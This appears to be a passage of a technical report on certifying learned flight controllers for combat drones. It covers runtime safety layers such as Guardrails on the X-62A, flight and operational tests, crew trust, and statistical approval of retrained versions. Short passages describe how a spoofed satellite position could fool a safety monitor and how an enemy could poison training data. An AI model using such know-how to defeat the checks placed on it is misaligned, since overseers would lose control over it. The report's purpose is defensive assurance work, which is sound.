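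The standard also requires the designer to work out the layer's coverage, which is the set of conditions in which the monitor can detect the danger and a backup manoeuvre can deal with it. Suppose the example drone's monitor works at any bank angle, but engineers have verified the backup only for banks of up to 90°. The layer then covers only those banks, and the drone may not fly beyond them. If a retrained version of the controller starts the turn by rolling the drone upside down, the proof of the layer is still correct but no longer applies to what the drone does. Engineers would have to verify a backup for inverted flight or prevent the controller from rolling the drone that far. A programme can therefore change the controller without repeating the proof only if the new version keeps the drone within the layer's coverage.

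*ASTM F3269*, by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, explains the reasoning behind the current edition of the standard, which several of them helped to write. The safety layer must meet the level of assurance that the learned controller would otherwise have needed. If a controller failure could kill people, the layer needs the most rigorous development that aviation demands. Developers therefore do this assurance work on a small program that stays the same instead of a large network that changes every eight weeks. ASTM also advises designers not to use a safety layer to make up for a badly designed controller.

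A backup can be very crude. Nagarajan and colleagues describe a German cargo drone project in which the safety layer ends the flight if the aircraft leaves its permitted area, so that the drone cannot reach people on the ground. An expendable combat drone could use the same method over empty sea.

The standard, which ASTM still lists as active, is meant to let developers upgrade the complex function after certification with as few changes to the approval as possible. Some changes may still be needed. For example, testers have to measure effectiveness again because it depends on the controller itself.

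Christensen and colleagues built a safety net for collision avoidance, but engineers have to rebuild its table of corrections after retraining the controller. A layer that monitors the aircraft's motion avoids this step because it needs no list of the controller's errors.

### How Guardrails finds the safe set

Singletary and colleagues developed a safety layer called Guardrails and tested it on the X-62A. As the aircraft approaches a limit, Guardrails gradually mixes the backup manoeuvre into the pilot's commands rather than switching from one to the other all at once.

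Many times during a flight, Guardrails uses a model of the aircraft to predict what would happen if the backup manoeuvre began immediately. It records the smallest distance to the limit along that predicted path:

$$h=\min_{0\le t\le T}\ \text{margin}(t)$$

Here $T$ is the length of the prediction. Guardrails also checks that the predicted path ends in a condition that the backup can hold safely indefinitely. If it does and $h$ is above zero, the backup would still work. The safe set is the set of all states from which the backup would work.

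Suppose the diving drone from the earlier example is 1,150 feet above its minimum height. Its recovery would use 1,066 feet, so $h$ is 84 feet. In level flight at the same height, $h$ would be 1,150 feet. When several limits apply, Guardrails uses the smallest margin. The X-62A's distance from an airspace boundary therefore became a time to collision, which also accounts for how fast the aircraft was approaching the boundary.

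On the X-62A, the backup manoeuvre was a level turn of 180° in whichever direction was shorter. It holds the aircraft's height and turns it away from the boundary. Its radius is

$$R=\frac{V^2}{g\tan\phi}$$

where $V$ is the speed, $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity and $\phi$ is the bank angle. At 800 feet a second and a 60° bank, the radius is about 11,500 feet, so an aircraft flying straight at a boundary has to start turning more than two miles away. At a 75° bank it needs about one mile, but the wings have to produce 3.9 g to hold the height. The design assumes that the aircraft is upright when the turn begins.

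### A worked example of the blend

Guardrails calculates the final command with the formula

$$k=(1-L)\,k_{\text{desired}}+L\,k_{\text{backup}},\qquad L=e^{-b\max(0,h)}$$

The desired command comes from the pilot or the learned controller. The backup's share, $L$, is close to 0 far from the limit and reaches 1 at the edge of the safe set. The designer chooses $b$, which sets how quickly control passes to the backup.

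Suppose the designer of the example drone wants an equal mix at 500 feet of margin. Then $e^{-500b}=0.5$, so

$$b=\frac{\ln 2}{500}\approx 0.00139\text{ per foot}$$

and the backup's share halves with every further 500 feet. Suppose also that the learned controller commands 0 g, which lets the drone fall like a thrown ball, while the backup commands a 4 g pull-up.

| Predicted margin $h$ | Backup's share $L$ | Blended command |
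|---|---|---|
| 2,000 feet | 0.06 | 0.94 × 0 g + 0.06 × 4 g = about 0.25 g |
| 1,000 feet | 0.25 | 0.75 × 0 g + 0.25 × 4 g = 1 g |
| 500 feet | 0.50 | 0.50 × 0 g + 0.50 × 4 g = 2 g |
| 0 feet | 1.00 | 0 × 0 g + 1 × 4 g = 4 g |

With the wings level, a 1 g command is enough to stop the nose from dropping further, so the layer has cancelled the dive command with 1,000 feet of margin left. Doubling $b$ would cut the backup's share at 1,000 feet from 25% to about 6%, but more of the shift to the backup would then happen close to the limit.

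At the edge of the safe set, $L$ is 1 and the backup alone flies the aircraft. The backup still works from every state on the edge, so the aircraft stays inside the set whatever the controller commands. This mathematical guarantee is for the model, and it applies to the real aircraft only as far as the model is accurate.

### What the flights in September 2024 showed

The US Air Force Test Pilot School flew Guardrails from 9 to 20 September 2024. A human pilot completed 14 test points in five flights and tried to break the limits. Singletary and colleagues count all 14 as successes, although 14 trials can at best rule out failure rates above about 19%.

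In one test, the team set limits of 0.2 and 4 g on the load factor, which is the wings' lift divided by the aircraft's weight. The pilot pulled hard and commanded far more than 4 g. Guardrails cut the command to 4 g, but the measured load still exceeded the limit by fractions of a g. The team had limited only the command, not the load itself. In their model the load could not overshoot the command, but the real aircraft responded in a more complicated way. Under F3269, the layer fails if the outer boundary is violated at all, so these overshoots would count as failures unless the true structural limit was higher than 4 g. Singletary and colleagues suggest adding a margin or using a better model of the response.

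For the height test, the team set a floor of 18,700 feet and a ceiling of 22,700 feet. The aircraft stayed between them, and the pilot kept partial control throughout. However, while he pushed down at the floor, the aircraft bobbed up and down as control shifted between him and the backup. A stronger backup would reduce the bobbing, but the team didn't want to leave the pilot with less control. A drone has no one on board, so its designers could choose the stronger backup.

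Guardrails also kept the X-62A out of forbidden airspace. As the aircraft approached the boundary, the layer banked it until it flew parallel to the boundary. The pilot tried to roll across for about 25 seconds, but the layer held the aircraft on that path. Later tests combined the boundary with height and load limits. In one ten-minute test, the pilot repeatedly tried to break the limits.

The calculations behind these results treated the aircraft as a point moving at constant airspeed and ignored wind. At 800 feet a second and a 60° bank, turning parallel to the boundary takes about 23 seconds. In that time, a 60-knot wind blowing towards the boundary would carry the aircraft about 2,300 feet further than the model predicts. Singletary and colleagues also report rapid losses of speed in some tests and suggest limits on pitch and on the angle at which the wings meet the air. A slow aircraft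 can't pull up as hard, and a constant-speed model doesn't predict this.

The team cites earlier work on small drones and legged robots in which guarantees based on simple models held up in practice. That supports the method, but each new aircraft needs its own check. In the diving example, if the drone takes 1.3 seconds to roll its wings level instead of the modelled 1.0, the recovery uses another 120 feet. The drone then ends up 36 feet too low instead of having 84 feet to spare.

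### Learned controllers under a safety layer

Singletary and colleagues present Guardrails as suitable for human and AI pilots, but a human flew all of these tests. A pilot who tries to break the limits is a demanding test of the layer. A learned controller could still cause problems that he did not, because it may change its commands 50 times a second. It could also have made millions of attempts to exploit the layer during training.

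Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Act*, trained controllers under a safety layer in simulation to keep four systems steady: a pendulum, a cart with a pole balanced on it, and two versions of a four-rotor drone. Each controller chose a command and how long to hold it before the next update. The safety layer predicted the result one step ahead and, if it was unsafe, replaced the whole command. The training score rewarded long gaps between updates and penalised every override.

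When the reward for long gaps was high, the layer had to keep overriding some controllers. Such a system may be safe, but the layer is controlling much of the flight. For the example drone, the programme should therefore record how often the layer intervenes with each new release. A sharp rise could mean that retraining has made the controller worse, even if no drone hits the ground.

The study also shows how hard it is to extend a proof to complex aircraft. A mathematical check confirmed that the backup would steady the three simpler systems in a simplified model of each. The same check failed for the full three-dimensional drone, whose state takes 12 numbers to describe. Its backup therefore had no formal guarantee, although the drone flew well in simulation and its best controller needed no overrides.

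### Hard switching and blending compared

| | Hard switching | Blending in Guardrails |
|---|---|---|
| Source of commands | The controller or the backup, never both | A mixture near the limit |
| Start of the intervention | At a set threshold | Gradually, from well before the limit |
| Typical side effect | A jolt, or rapid switching back and forth | Bobbing near the limit |
| Effect on a learned turn | Full strength until the takeover, then none | Weaker over a wide band |
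| Fit with F3269 | Matches its design | Conflicts with the rule of one source, as written |
| Use so far | In service on the F-16 | 14 test points with a human pilot |

Blending works well when an aircraft has to fly along a limit for a long time, as the X-62A did beside the forbidden airspace. It works less well when the learned controller and the backup conflict. If one commands a hard roll to the left and the other an equally hard roll to the right, an equal mix commands no roll. The drone then flies straight on and uses up its margin until the backup's share grows. In the model it stays within the limit, but for a while it flies neither manoeuvre properly.

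For the example drone, a late hard switch seems better at the minimum height, because a weaker turn may not defeat the missile. Suppose the controller commands a level turn at 6 g and the backup commands 2 g. An equal mix gives 4 g, which makes the turn radius about 50% larger at the same speed. A sudden takeover would be unpleasant for a pilot but does less harm on an uncrewed aircraft. The designer must still prevent rapid switching, for instance by requiring a larger margin to return control to the controller than to take it away.

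### Whether the layer itself can be trusted

If the safety layer shares a sensor with the learned controller, such as the height sensor, one fault can make both fail. The layer is then not the independent safety mechanism that MIL-STD-882E requires for a lower software control category. Separate sensors and cross-checks help with ordinary faults.

Deliberate interference is harder to deal with. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026), which concerns mobile phone networks, finds that the known guarantees for such layers assume that the monitor's measurement error is zero or random. If random errors make a monitor miss one danger in 1,000, engineers can include that rate in their calculations, but an enemy who controls the measurement can make the monitor miss the danger every time. Someone could feed the example drone a false satellite position that drifts by 3 feet a second. Each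 reading would look plausible given the previous one, but after ten minutes the error would be 1,800 feet, and the layer would be holding the drone behind a boundary in the wrong place.

The monitor's code can also contain errors. NASA engineers write some monitors in Copilot, a language for stating conditions on sensor readings, and a compiler translates them into C code that runs on the aircraft. Scott, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)*, built a tool that proves, for each monitor, that the C code raises the same alarms as the Copilot version. While developing the tool, they found several faults in the compiler, one of which made a function return 1 instead of 0 when its input was zero. NASA's Langley Research Center has used the tool on monitors that flew on its drones and warned of dangerous mode changes, such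 as switching to autopilot without a satellite navigation signal.

Such a proof covers only the translation. If an engineer enters a minimum height of 500 feet instead of 5,000, the tool will still confirm that the C code applies the entered limit correctly. Scott and colleagues also assume, without proving it, that other software works correctly, including the standard compiler that turns C into machine code and the software that responds to an alarm. The backup manoeuvre therefore needs its own verification, and someone has to check the limits against real operating conditions.

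Even a correct safety layer may act too late after battle damage. For example, a drone with a damaged wing may not be able to climb as the layer's model predicts. Designers can add margin, but the layer will then intervene earlier.

### What an early intervention costs in a fight

Singletary and colleagues acknowledge that Guardrails began to act relatively far from the height floor. Intervening that early in combat could make the drone lose the engagement. Suppose the example drone survives 85% of missiles when it can turn freely and 55% when the layer weakens its turn. If the layer intervenes in one turn out of ten, survival falls to 82%, which still meets the 80% requirement. If the enemy learns to attack when the drone is flying low, so that the layer intervenes in half of all turns, survival falls to 70%. A fixed backup manoeuvre also makes the drone easier to predict near its limits.

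Testers should measure effectiveness with the safety layer switched on. Developers should also train the controller with it on, so that the controller can learn to start turning where the drone has enough room. F3269 calls for designers to set an acceptable rate of false alarms, and a combat programme could express that rate in terms of the drones lost as a result.

The standard also allows limits to change during a flight. A programme could lower the minimum height when a missile is close, because staying above it is no use if the missile then destroys the drone. Limits that protect other people, such as an airspace boundary that keeps the drone away from a town, should not be relaxed even when the drone is about to be hit.

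### Limits that a safety layer cannot enforce

Guardrails did not include collision avoidance with other aircraft. Singletary and colleagues suggest adding the distance to nearby aircraft to the margin and using an evasive manoeuvre as the backup. Until a safety layer can do this, the level turn it commands could take the drone into a friendly jet. Other aircraft are harder to avoid than the ground because they move, and their pilots may turn the same way as the drone.

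A safety layer can enforce some limits on the use of weapons, such as blocking a release outside the assigned area, after the time limit or without an operator's command. It can't easily check whether the object in front of the drone is the one the operator selected, because a simple, fixed program can't recognise the object reliably. If the layer used a second trained network for this, engineers would have to verify that network too.

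Most work on safety layers has dealt with vehicle safety, according to *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026). Its framework also checks whether a high-level command leaves a car able to reach its checkpoints, avoid restricted areas and stay within its remaining budget. A similar check on the example drone could reject a pursuit that would leave too little fuel to get home, but it would still accept an attack on the wrong aircraft if that aircraft was close enough.

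## Flight-testing and operational testing before fielding

Running more simulations may not reveal an error in the simulator's own model, so a drone also has to fly before an armed force can rely on it. Test teams increase the danger in small steps and stop when the aircraft does something they did not expect. Learned controllers tested this way have flown safely close to crewed fighters. However, none of the public accounts considered here gives a failure rate or describes an operational test of a learned combat manoeuvre.

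### The order of the tests

The X-62A flights belonged to Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a DARPA programme that used dogfighting as a test case for trust in combat software. *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning* (Search, 2025) reports that ACE teams tested controllers first in software, then on flight hardware connected to a simulator, and only then in the air. The table extends that order to the example drone. Its stopping rules are illustrative, and a real programme would have to set its own.

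| Step | What testers do | What should stop progress |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Run random engagements and trained attackers | A broken limit, or survival below 80% |
| Hardware on the ground | Connect the drone's flight computer to the simulator | Commands that arrive late or differ from the simulated ones |
| Flight without the learned controller | Check the airframe, the autopilot and the safety layer | Any unexplained fault, or a recovery that crosses the outer boundary |
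| Learned turn against a simulated missile | Fly high, with no other aircraft near | A takeover that nobody can explain, or motion outside the predicted range |
| Learned turn near a real aircraft | Start far apart and reduce the distance in stages | A pass closer than planned |
| Real and simulated opponents together | Add simulated fighters and missiles to a live flight | Data delays large enough to change the result |
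| Exercise with ordinary units | Let squadron crews operate and maintain the drone | Survival below 80%, or crews who cannot predict the drone |

A test team may need to stop after a safe flight if the drone did not behave as the simulator predicted. Suppose the simulator predicts that the drone will lose between 300 and 380 feet of height in the learned turn, and the real drone loses 450. The drone is in no danger, but the simulator is wrong about something, and the team used it to plan the next, riskier test. The team should write down the limits for stopping before the flight, because it will be tempted to carry on after an expensive flight in which nothing broke. Testing can resume from the ground tests if the team repairs a loose connector, but it goes back to simulation if the developer retrains the controller.

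The example drone has no cockpit for a safety pilot, so its developer could first fly the controller on a crewed aircraft such as the X-62A, which engineers can program to handle like other aircraft, according to DARPA. That aircraft would not reproduce the drone's sensors or structure. When the drone itself flies the turn, it relies for protection on the safety layer and a radio command that switches off the learned controller.

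### The first flights under learned controllers

In December 2022, EpiSci, PhysicsAI, Shield AI and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory flew different controllers on the X-62A over several days. They varied the starting conditions and used simulated opponents and weapons. DARPA had planned to fly smaller aircraft first, but the X-62A allowed it to skip that step and save a year or more.

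Lt. Col. Ryan Hefron, who managed ACE, reported no major problems but "some differences compared to simulation-based results". DARPA did not say what differed or by how much. His description would fit either a slightly slow roll or a far more serious error, such as a turn in the wrong direction.

Search reports that a team from the Air Force and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology also joined ACE and trained a liquid time-constant network to fly a live aircraft within six months. This type of network carries an internal state from one moment to the next, which gives it the memory needed to adapt during a mission, but a live flight alone doesn't show that it adapted.

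### The dogfights of September 2023

Kohler (2024) reports in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* that the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights. The flights therefore did not all test the same system. The average of about 4,800 lines per flight is a poor measure of how much the flying changed, because one altered line can reverse a turn. Air & Space Forces Magazine places all 21 flights before the dogfights, while Kohler's account appears to include the dogfights in the total.

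The dogfights took place over a couple of weeks above Edwards Air Force Base in California. The X-62A flew against a human-piloted F-16. It began with defensive manoeuvres, which was safer because the human pilot did the chasing and could control the distance, and then went on the offensive. Some engagements began head-to-head, and others with one aircraft already at a disadvantage.

Kohler reports that the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour in the nose-to-nose engagements. Air & Space Forces Magazine gives the speed as Mach 2. Both figures are more plausible as closing speeds than as the speed of either aircraft in a turning fight. At 1,200 miles per hour, a gap of 10,000 feet closes in 5.7 seconds and one of 2,000 feet in 1.1 seconds. At the smaller distance, a safety pilot has almost no time to correct a late mistake, so the team has to judge from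 wider passes whether the controller will keep clear. The winning software in the AlphaDogfight simulations had come within 100 feet of its opponent, a risk nobody would accept with a person in the other aircraft.

### What the dogfights showed and what remains secret

The X-62A's safety pilots could disconnect the learned controller at any moment, but Kohler reports that they never had to during the dogfights. According to a DARPA video cited in Breaking Defense's *In a ‘world first,’ DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet*, the aircraft never violated human norms for safe flight, and the team sometimes revised flight control software within a day. The flights are therefore good evidence that learned controllers can fly safely near a crewed fighter under close supervision, and that engineers can change the software quickly between flights.

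Officials withheld the win-loss ratio on national security grounds. The public accounts also omit the number of engagements, so nobody outside the programme can calculate a failure rate from the clean safety record. Even 29 independent engagements without a takeover would rule out only takeover rates above about 1 in 10. That calculation also assumes the controller stayed the same throughout, which is doubtful because the programme changed its software so often.

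The public record provides almost no support for an effectiveness requirement, because such a requirement depends on who wins. Hefron told reporters that asking who won "doesn't necessarily capture the nuance" of the testing, which is fair for a programme whose main purpose was safe flight.

The learned controller also received the other aircraft's data directly instead of detecting that aircraft with sensors, according to Search, a test pilot. That data may amount to fewer than 100 values, while real sensors can deliver megabits every second. The dogfights therefore tested how the controller manoeuvred when given its opponent's position.

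When the X-62A test results were announced, Col. James Valpiani, then head of the Air Force Test Pilot School, said there was no pathway to flight certification for an aircraft controlled by machine learning. The X-62A could fly without that certification because it was an experimental aircraft with safety pilots on board, but a drone in service would not be experimental and would have no pilot on board.

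### Live sensors and ordinary F-16s

In the 27 intercepts mentioned earlier, flown in April 2026, the X-62A had to follow its target, a T-38 jet trainer, with a live sensor. Previous tests had relied more on simulated target information. *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts* (Ryan, 2026) also describes a parallel project, Have Holidays, which tested rules meant to keep autonomous aircraft within limits set by their operators. Ryan doesn't say how many intercepts were attempted or whether the T-38 tried to escape, so the 27 intercepts don't provide a success rate against an enemy.

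The Air Force has also converted F-16s into test aircraft under its VENOM programme. The team ran simulations from 2024 and spent months testing engines and systems on the ground. Pilots then flew the modified aircraft in June 2026 to check that it worked properly, and an AI agent took control in July with a pilot on board, according to DVIDS's *VENOM program progresses to piloted flights, autonomy tests* (2026). A cockpit switch returns control to the pilot. DARPA reports that the conversion leaves the F-16's core software unchanged. Much of the existing evidence about ordinary flight should therefore remain useful. DARPA calls the agent an AI model, which suggests that it was trained, but neither account describes its training or its manoeuvres.

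DARPA plans to use these F-16s in its Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR) programme, which will study combat beyond visual range with several aircraft. Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* describes this as the next step now that AI routinely flies mock dogfights at close range. According to Search, DARPA also plans to use AIR to study incomplete information and concept drift, in which the situation changes until what the software learned no longer applies.

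Long-range combat is safer to test in one respect, because the aircraft can stay many miles apart. But testers will not fire missiles at a crewed jet, so they have to calculate whether each simulated shot would have hit. An error in the missile model then affects the flight results just as it affects the simulation.

### Learned controllers on the Swedish Gripen

The German company Helsing and Saab have flown a controller that is definitely learned. Helsing's Centaur took control of a Gripen E over the Baltic Sea on 28 May and 3 June 2025, with a safety pilot on board. *AI agent completes air combat test flight on Gripen E fighter* (Taylor, 2025) reports that Centaur manoeuvred beyond visual range against a second Gripen flown by a human pilot and issued commands to fire. Helsing says that Centaur trains by reinforcement learning against copies of itself and uses the aircraft's own sensors.

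These flights used sensors in a way that was closer to combat than the 2023 dogfights, and took place less than six months after the project began. Taylor gives no results for the engagements. Two days of flying are too few to reveal the kind of weakness that attackers found in Go programs, which had also trained against themselves.

Saab has since flown its own simulation-trained controller on the Gripen E. Shephard Media's *Saab’s flight-tested AI agents signal new era of crewed-uncrewed fighter systems* reports that the company expects the technology to enter operational testing or use within months. Those are very different milestones, because operational testing is supposed to supply evidence for the decision to use the technology.

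### Drones that fly with crewed fighters

The US Navy mixed real and simulated aircraft in a trial on 11 December 2025. Two BQM-177A jets, which normally serve as aerial targets, flew under Shield AI's Hivemind software alongside a virtual F/A-18 and against two simulated adversaries. Taylor (2026), in *AI-enabled autonomy demonstration conducted by U.S. Navy for Collaborative Combat Aircraft effort*, doesn't say whether any manoeuvre was learned. This kind of test lets a drone face several enemies without the risk of hitting them, but it needs fast data links. If the position of a simulated missile flying at 800 metres a second arrives 0.2 seconds late, the missile has already moved 160 metres from the position the drone is reacting to.

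The Air Force is testing General Atomics' YFQ-42A and Anduril's YFQ-44A as Collaborative Combat Aircraft, drones meant to fight beside crewed jets. Shield AI's Hivemind autonomy software first flew on the YFQ-44A in February 2026, in a test that included "mid-mission updates" (Taylor, 2026, *Autonomy software flight test completed on YFQ-44A aircraft by Shield AI*). Shield AI did not describe these updates, which may have been only new orders, so the phrase is not evidence that the software learned in flight.

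A YFQ-42A crashed shortly after take-off on 6 April 2026, injuring no one. Ryan's *YFQ-42A Back In Flight Test Program* reports that General Atomics traced the accident to the autopilot's calculation of the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity, changed the software and resumed flights. Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* says the fault was in a newly designed, high-performance autopilot, and neither account mentions a learned controller.

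An error in the assumed weight could also defeat a safety layer. The diving drone in the previous section's example recovered with 84 feet to spare. If it is 10% heavier than its software assumes, the lift that should give 5 g gives only about 4.5 g, and the recovery uses another 85 feet. The drone then drops just below its minimum height, even if the learned controller has done nothing unusual. Testers should therefore repeat recoveries with full and nearly empty tanks, and before and after a weapon release. Weapon release is already relevant to the YFQ-42A, which has launched an AIM-120 air-to-air missile from its internal bay (Singsit, 2026, *YFQ-42 CCA launches AIM-120 from internal bay*).

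*General Atomics FQ-42A Vengeance CCA Now Flying Together With USAF Fighters* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the General Atomics drone was flying with crewed fighters, but tests of actual teamwork were still to come. The test in which an F-22 pilot directed a YFQ-44A followed in October. Shield AI later said that the Hivemind software carried out the pilot's orders, according to Defense Daily's *Hivemind Enabled Drone Teaming for USAF CCA Last Month, Shield AI Says*. On 26 October, Hivemind also flew several of the drones in formation and through tactics for fighting aircraft beyond visual range. Shield AI did not say how many drones took part or which types, UA.News reports.

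None of these accounts describes the drones' manoeuvres as learned. Shield AI trained the controllers it flew on the X-62A, but it can use hand-written rules, or a combination of the two, in another product. Before citing the drone flights as evidence for a learned turn, a programme would have to show that a learned controller was flying.

### Exercise Emerald Flag

In early December 2026, two YFQ-42s and two YFQ-44s arrived in Florida for Emerald Flag, their first exercise with a large force of crewed aircraft. In September, Lt. Col. Lyndon Bartlett of the Air Force's Experimental Operations Unit had said that his unit had not yet done such an exercise with these drones "for real", according to UA.News' *US Air Force drones head to first large-scale exercise in Florida*.

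A large exercise can show whether a drone gets in the way of other aircraft, or whether its orders arrive when many units use the same radio network. The Emerald Flag exercise usually focuses on networks and command systems, so it may provide much more evidence about communication than about manoeuvres. A specialised experimental unit's performance in the exercise also doesn't show how an ordinary squadron would cope.

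### What operational testing adds

Developers usually test a well-maintained aircraft with staff who know its weaknesses. Operational testers should use the drone as a squadron would receive it, with the squadron's own mechanics, spare parts and manuals. A worn actuator might slow the example drone's roll by 0.3 seconds, or dirt on a sensor window might delay the missile warning. The learned controller may then fly the correct turn too late. If testers replace the faulty drone before each flight, their results will not show this failure.

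Jamming and sensor faults have similar effects. Search points out that radar warning receivers can report threats that don't exist, and that infrared sensors can lose a target against a low-contrast sky. When an aircraft loses satellite navigation, it relies on motion sensors, and the error in its estimated position often grows by 0.8 nautical miles an hour or more. At that rate, the error is about 0.7 km after half an hour. If the example drone and a friendly jet have drifted in opposite directions, the distance between their reported positions may be wrong by 1.5 km, and the drone's operating conditions allow the jet to be as close as 2 km. Testers should therefore jam satellite navigation well before the turn begins, so the error has time to build up.

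Opposing crews should include people who have never worked with the developer. A useful test would have them attack first with no knowledge of the turn, then after watching recordings of it, and finally after practising against the controller in a simulator. If the drone's survival rate falls from 90% to 85% and then to 60%, the average of 78% is close to the 80% requirement but does not show how quickly an enemy could learn to counter the turn.

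Because the example drone is uncrewed, testers can also fire a few real missiles at it with the warheads removed. So few shots would not establish a survival rate, but they could reveal an error in the missile model that affects every simulated shot.

### Whether crews can predict and trust the drone

A pilot who trusts the drone too little will keep watching it and have less time to command the mission. One who trusts it too much may send it into a fight it will lose. DARPA's *ACE* programme therefore set out to measure pilots' trust and calibrate it to what the software can do.

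ACE researchers put test pilots in L-29 jet trainers, where cockpit sensors recorded their physical responses. SoarTech, which worked on the first phase, modelled the pilots' trust by combining such data with how they used the system. The next step was to compare that trust with the dogfighting software's abilities, according to Halldale's *DARPA Selects SoarTech to Measure Human*. This comparison is essential because a relaxed pilot may be unaware of a danger.

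A pilot's physical comfort can also distort their trust in automation. In *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft* (2025), a test pilot's trust grew slowly during long stretches of smooth automated flight. It fell during tests that made the aircraft pitch up and down, even though the automation could control that motion more finely than the pilot. A fighter pilot watching a drone from another aircraft won't feel the drone's motion, and may judge the same manoeuvre differently.

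ACE also partly funded the work in Smith and Schnell's *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, which found that a system for directing pilots' attention improved task performance, increased trust and reduced mental workload. Better performance is encouraging, but more trust is good only if the pilots had trusted the software too little.

Testers can check calibration by comparing crews' expectations with measured results. For example, the controller described in the section on simulation survives 95% of missiles fired from the front but only 40% of those fired from behind. A crew that expects it to survive 90% of both is slightly cautious about frontal shots and dangerously overconfident about shots from behind. More flights against frontal shots would increase the crew's confidence without correcting its mistake about shots from behind.

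Crews also need to predict where the drone will go. Before each of 50 encounters, testers could show a pilot the positions of the drone, the missile and the pilot's own jet, and ask which way the drone will turn. Suppose the pilot is right 45 times, but all five mistakes occur when the jet is on the drone's left. The overall score of 90% doesn't show that the errors are concentrated where a wrong guess could cause a collision. The programme could retrain the controller or order crews to stay farther away on that side. Ordering crews to stay farther away is quicker, but they then have to keep that distance while they fight.

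## Approving a retrained version after fielding

Every eight weeks, the example drone's operator must decide whether to replace a controller that crews know with one that has never flown in service. If testers repeated the whole test programme, the next version would probably arrive before they finished. The approving authority therefore needs to know what the update changed and which old results still apply, and it needs a way to limit the damage if the tests missed something.

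### The update procedure, step by step

No official US procedure covers this case, because Manual 5000.101 requires regression tests after retraining but excludes reinforcement learning. The steps below are in a workable order for the example drone.

1. The developer records the new version, including its trained numbers, scoring terms, simulator version and every flight record used in training.
2. Before anyone sees a test result, the developer writes down what the update should change and what it should leave alone.
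3. Testers run regression tests, which include every situation in which an earlier version failed.
4. Testers run the old and new versions on identical simulated scenarios and examine each one in which the outcome differs.
5. The approving authority releases the new version to a few aircraft.
6. The operator monitors those aircraft and compares their flights with the test predictions.
7. The operator keeps the old version ready to reload, after checking that it still runs on the current flight computer.

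The record in step 1 lets investigators trace a fault to the data that caused it. It also helps against data poisoning, in which an enemy manipulates the training data. An enemy who knows that flight records are used to train the next version could fire badly aimed missiles from the left for several weeks, so that the controller learns to treat shots from that side as harmless. If testers find the weakness, the developer can use the record to identify which flights to remove from the training data.

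A Pentagon instruction in force since 8 September 2026 similarly requires software teams to record the models, versions and significant datasets they use to generate or test software (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*). A person must also approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions. The instruction deals mainly with AI that helps people write code, so it is unclear whether a retrained controller counts as an AI-generated change.

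For step 2, the developer might write that survival against missiles from behind should rise from 40% to at least 60%, that survival against frontal shots should stay near 95%, and that the turn should still lose between 300 and 380 feet of height. Without such a statement, a developer can later present any difference as an improvement.

### Comparing both versions on the same scenarios

Suppose testers run both versions on the same 1,000 scenarios, with the same missiles, starting positions and gusts. The old version fails 20 and the new one fails 15, a quarter fewer, but the full results are less reassuring than these totals.

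| | New version succeeds | New version fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version succeeds | 968 | 12 | 980 |
| Old version fails | 17 | 3 | 20 |
| Total | 985 | 15 | 1,000 |

Retraining has fixed 17 failures and introduced 12 new ones. Both versions got the same result in the other 971 scenarios, which therefore give no information about which version is better. A paired test, known as McNemar's test, uses only the 29 that changed. If the two versions were equally reliable overall, each changed scenario would be as likely to be a fix as a new failure, like the toss of a coin. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 17 to 12, in either direction, is

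$$p = 2\times\frac{1}{2^{29}}\sum_{k=0}^{12}\binom{29}{k}\approx 0.46$$

Two equally reliable versions would therefore produce a gap this large in almost half of such comparisons, so the testers have not shown that the new version is more reliable. To bring that chance below 5%, the new version would have needed at least 21 fixes against 8 new failures. A larger test could also show an improvement. If 10,000 scenarios gave the same proportions, with 170 fixes and 120 new failures, the chance would be about 0.4%.

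At 95% confidence, the new version's failure rate could be anywhere from about 1.6 percentage points lower to 0.6 points higher than the old version's, so the result does not show that the versions are equally good either. The new version would pass if the programme had agreed in advance to accept one up to 1 point worse, but it would fail if the programme had required proof of improvement. A small tolerance may be reasonable for a routine release, but if the update is meant to defeat a new missile, testers should require proof that it does better against that missile.

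Testers also have to examine each of the 12 new failures. In nine of them, the missile might destroy the drone. In the other three, the drone turns and hits a friendly jet, which the old version never did. The flight-safety requirement allows fewer than 1 such turn in 1,000. The programme should stop this release, even though total failures have fallen.

The choice of scenarios can bias the comparison. If testers fill the shared set with situations where the old version failed, almost any new version will look better. Those situations belong in the regression tests, while the shared set should cover the full range of operating conditions. For every release, the shared set should also include new scenarios that the developer has not seen.

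Retraining can change a drone's behaviour in important ways without affecting whether it survives. If the old version escapes by turning left and the new one by turning right, both pass a survival test, but a pilot flying on the right is now in danger. Differential testing can find such cases. The U.S. Department of Defense defines it in Manual 5000.101 as comparing the outputs of similar implementations and treating inconsistencies as signs of a fault. That definition is too strict for a retrained controller, because nearly every command will differ slightly. Testers could instead flag flight paths that differ by more than, say, 200 feet and check whether the written statement of intended changes explains the difference.

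### How much of the old evidence still counts

Supporting the flight-safety claim of fewer than 1 failure in 1,000 turns takes 2,995 trials without a failure. If the old version has completed them, the number of trials the new version needs depends on how much weight each old trial keeps. The table assumes no failures and one turn on each of the fleet's 200 flights a week.

| Weight of the old trials | New trials needed | Time to fly them |
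|---|---|---|
| Full | 0 | None |
| Half | 1,498 | About 7.5 weeks |
| None | 2,995 | About 15 weeks |

Evidence from earlier versions deserves full weight when the update cannot affect the claim it supports. Retraining the turn does not change the hand-written navigation software, so tests that cut the radio link to check containment remain valid. Evidence that the safety layer keeps the drone above its minimum height also remains valid, provided that the new version stays within the layer's verified coverage. Giving full weight to earlier evidence on the chance of hitting another aircraft would be very hard to defend, because that chance depends directly on how the drone turns.

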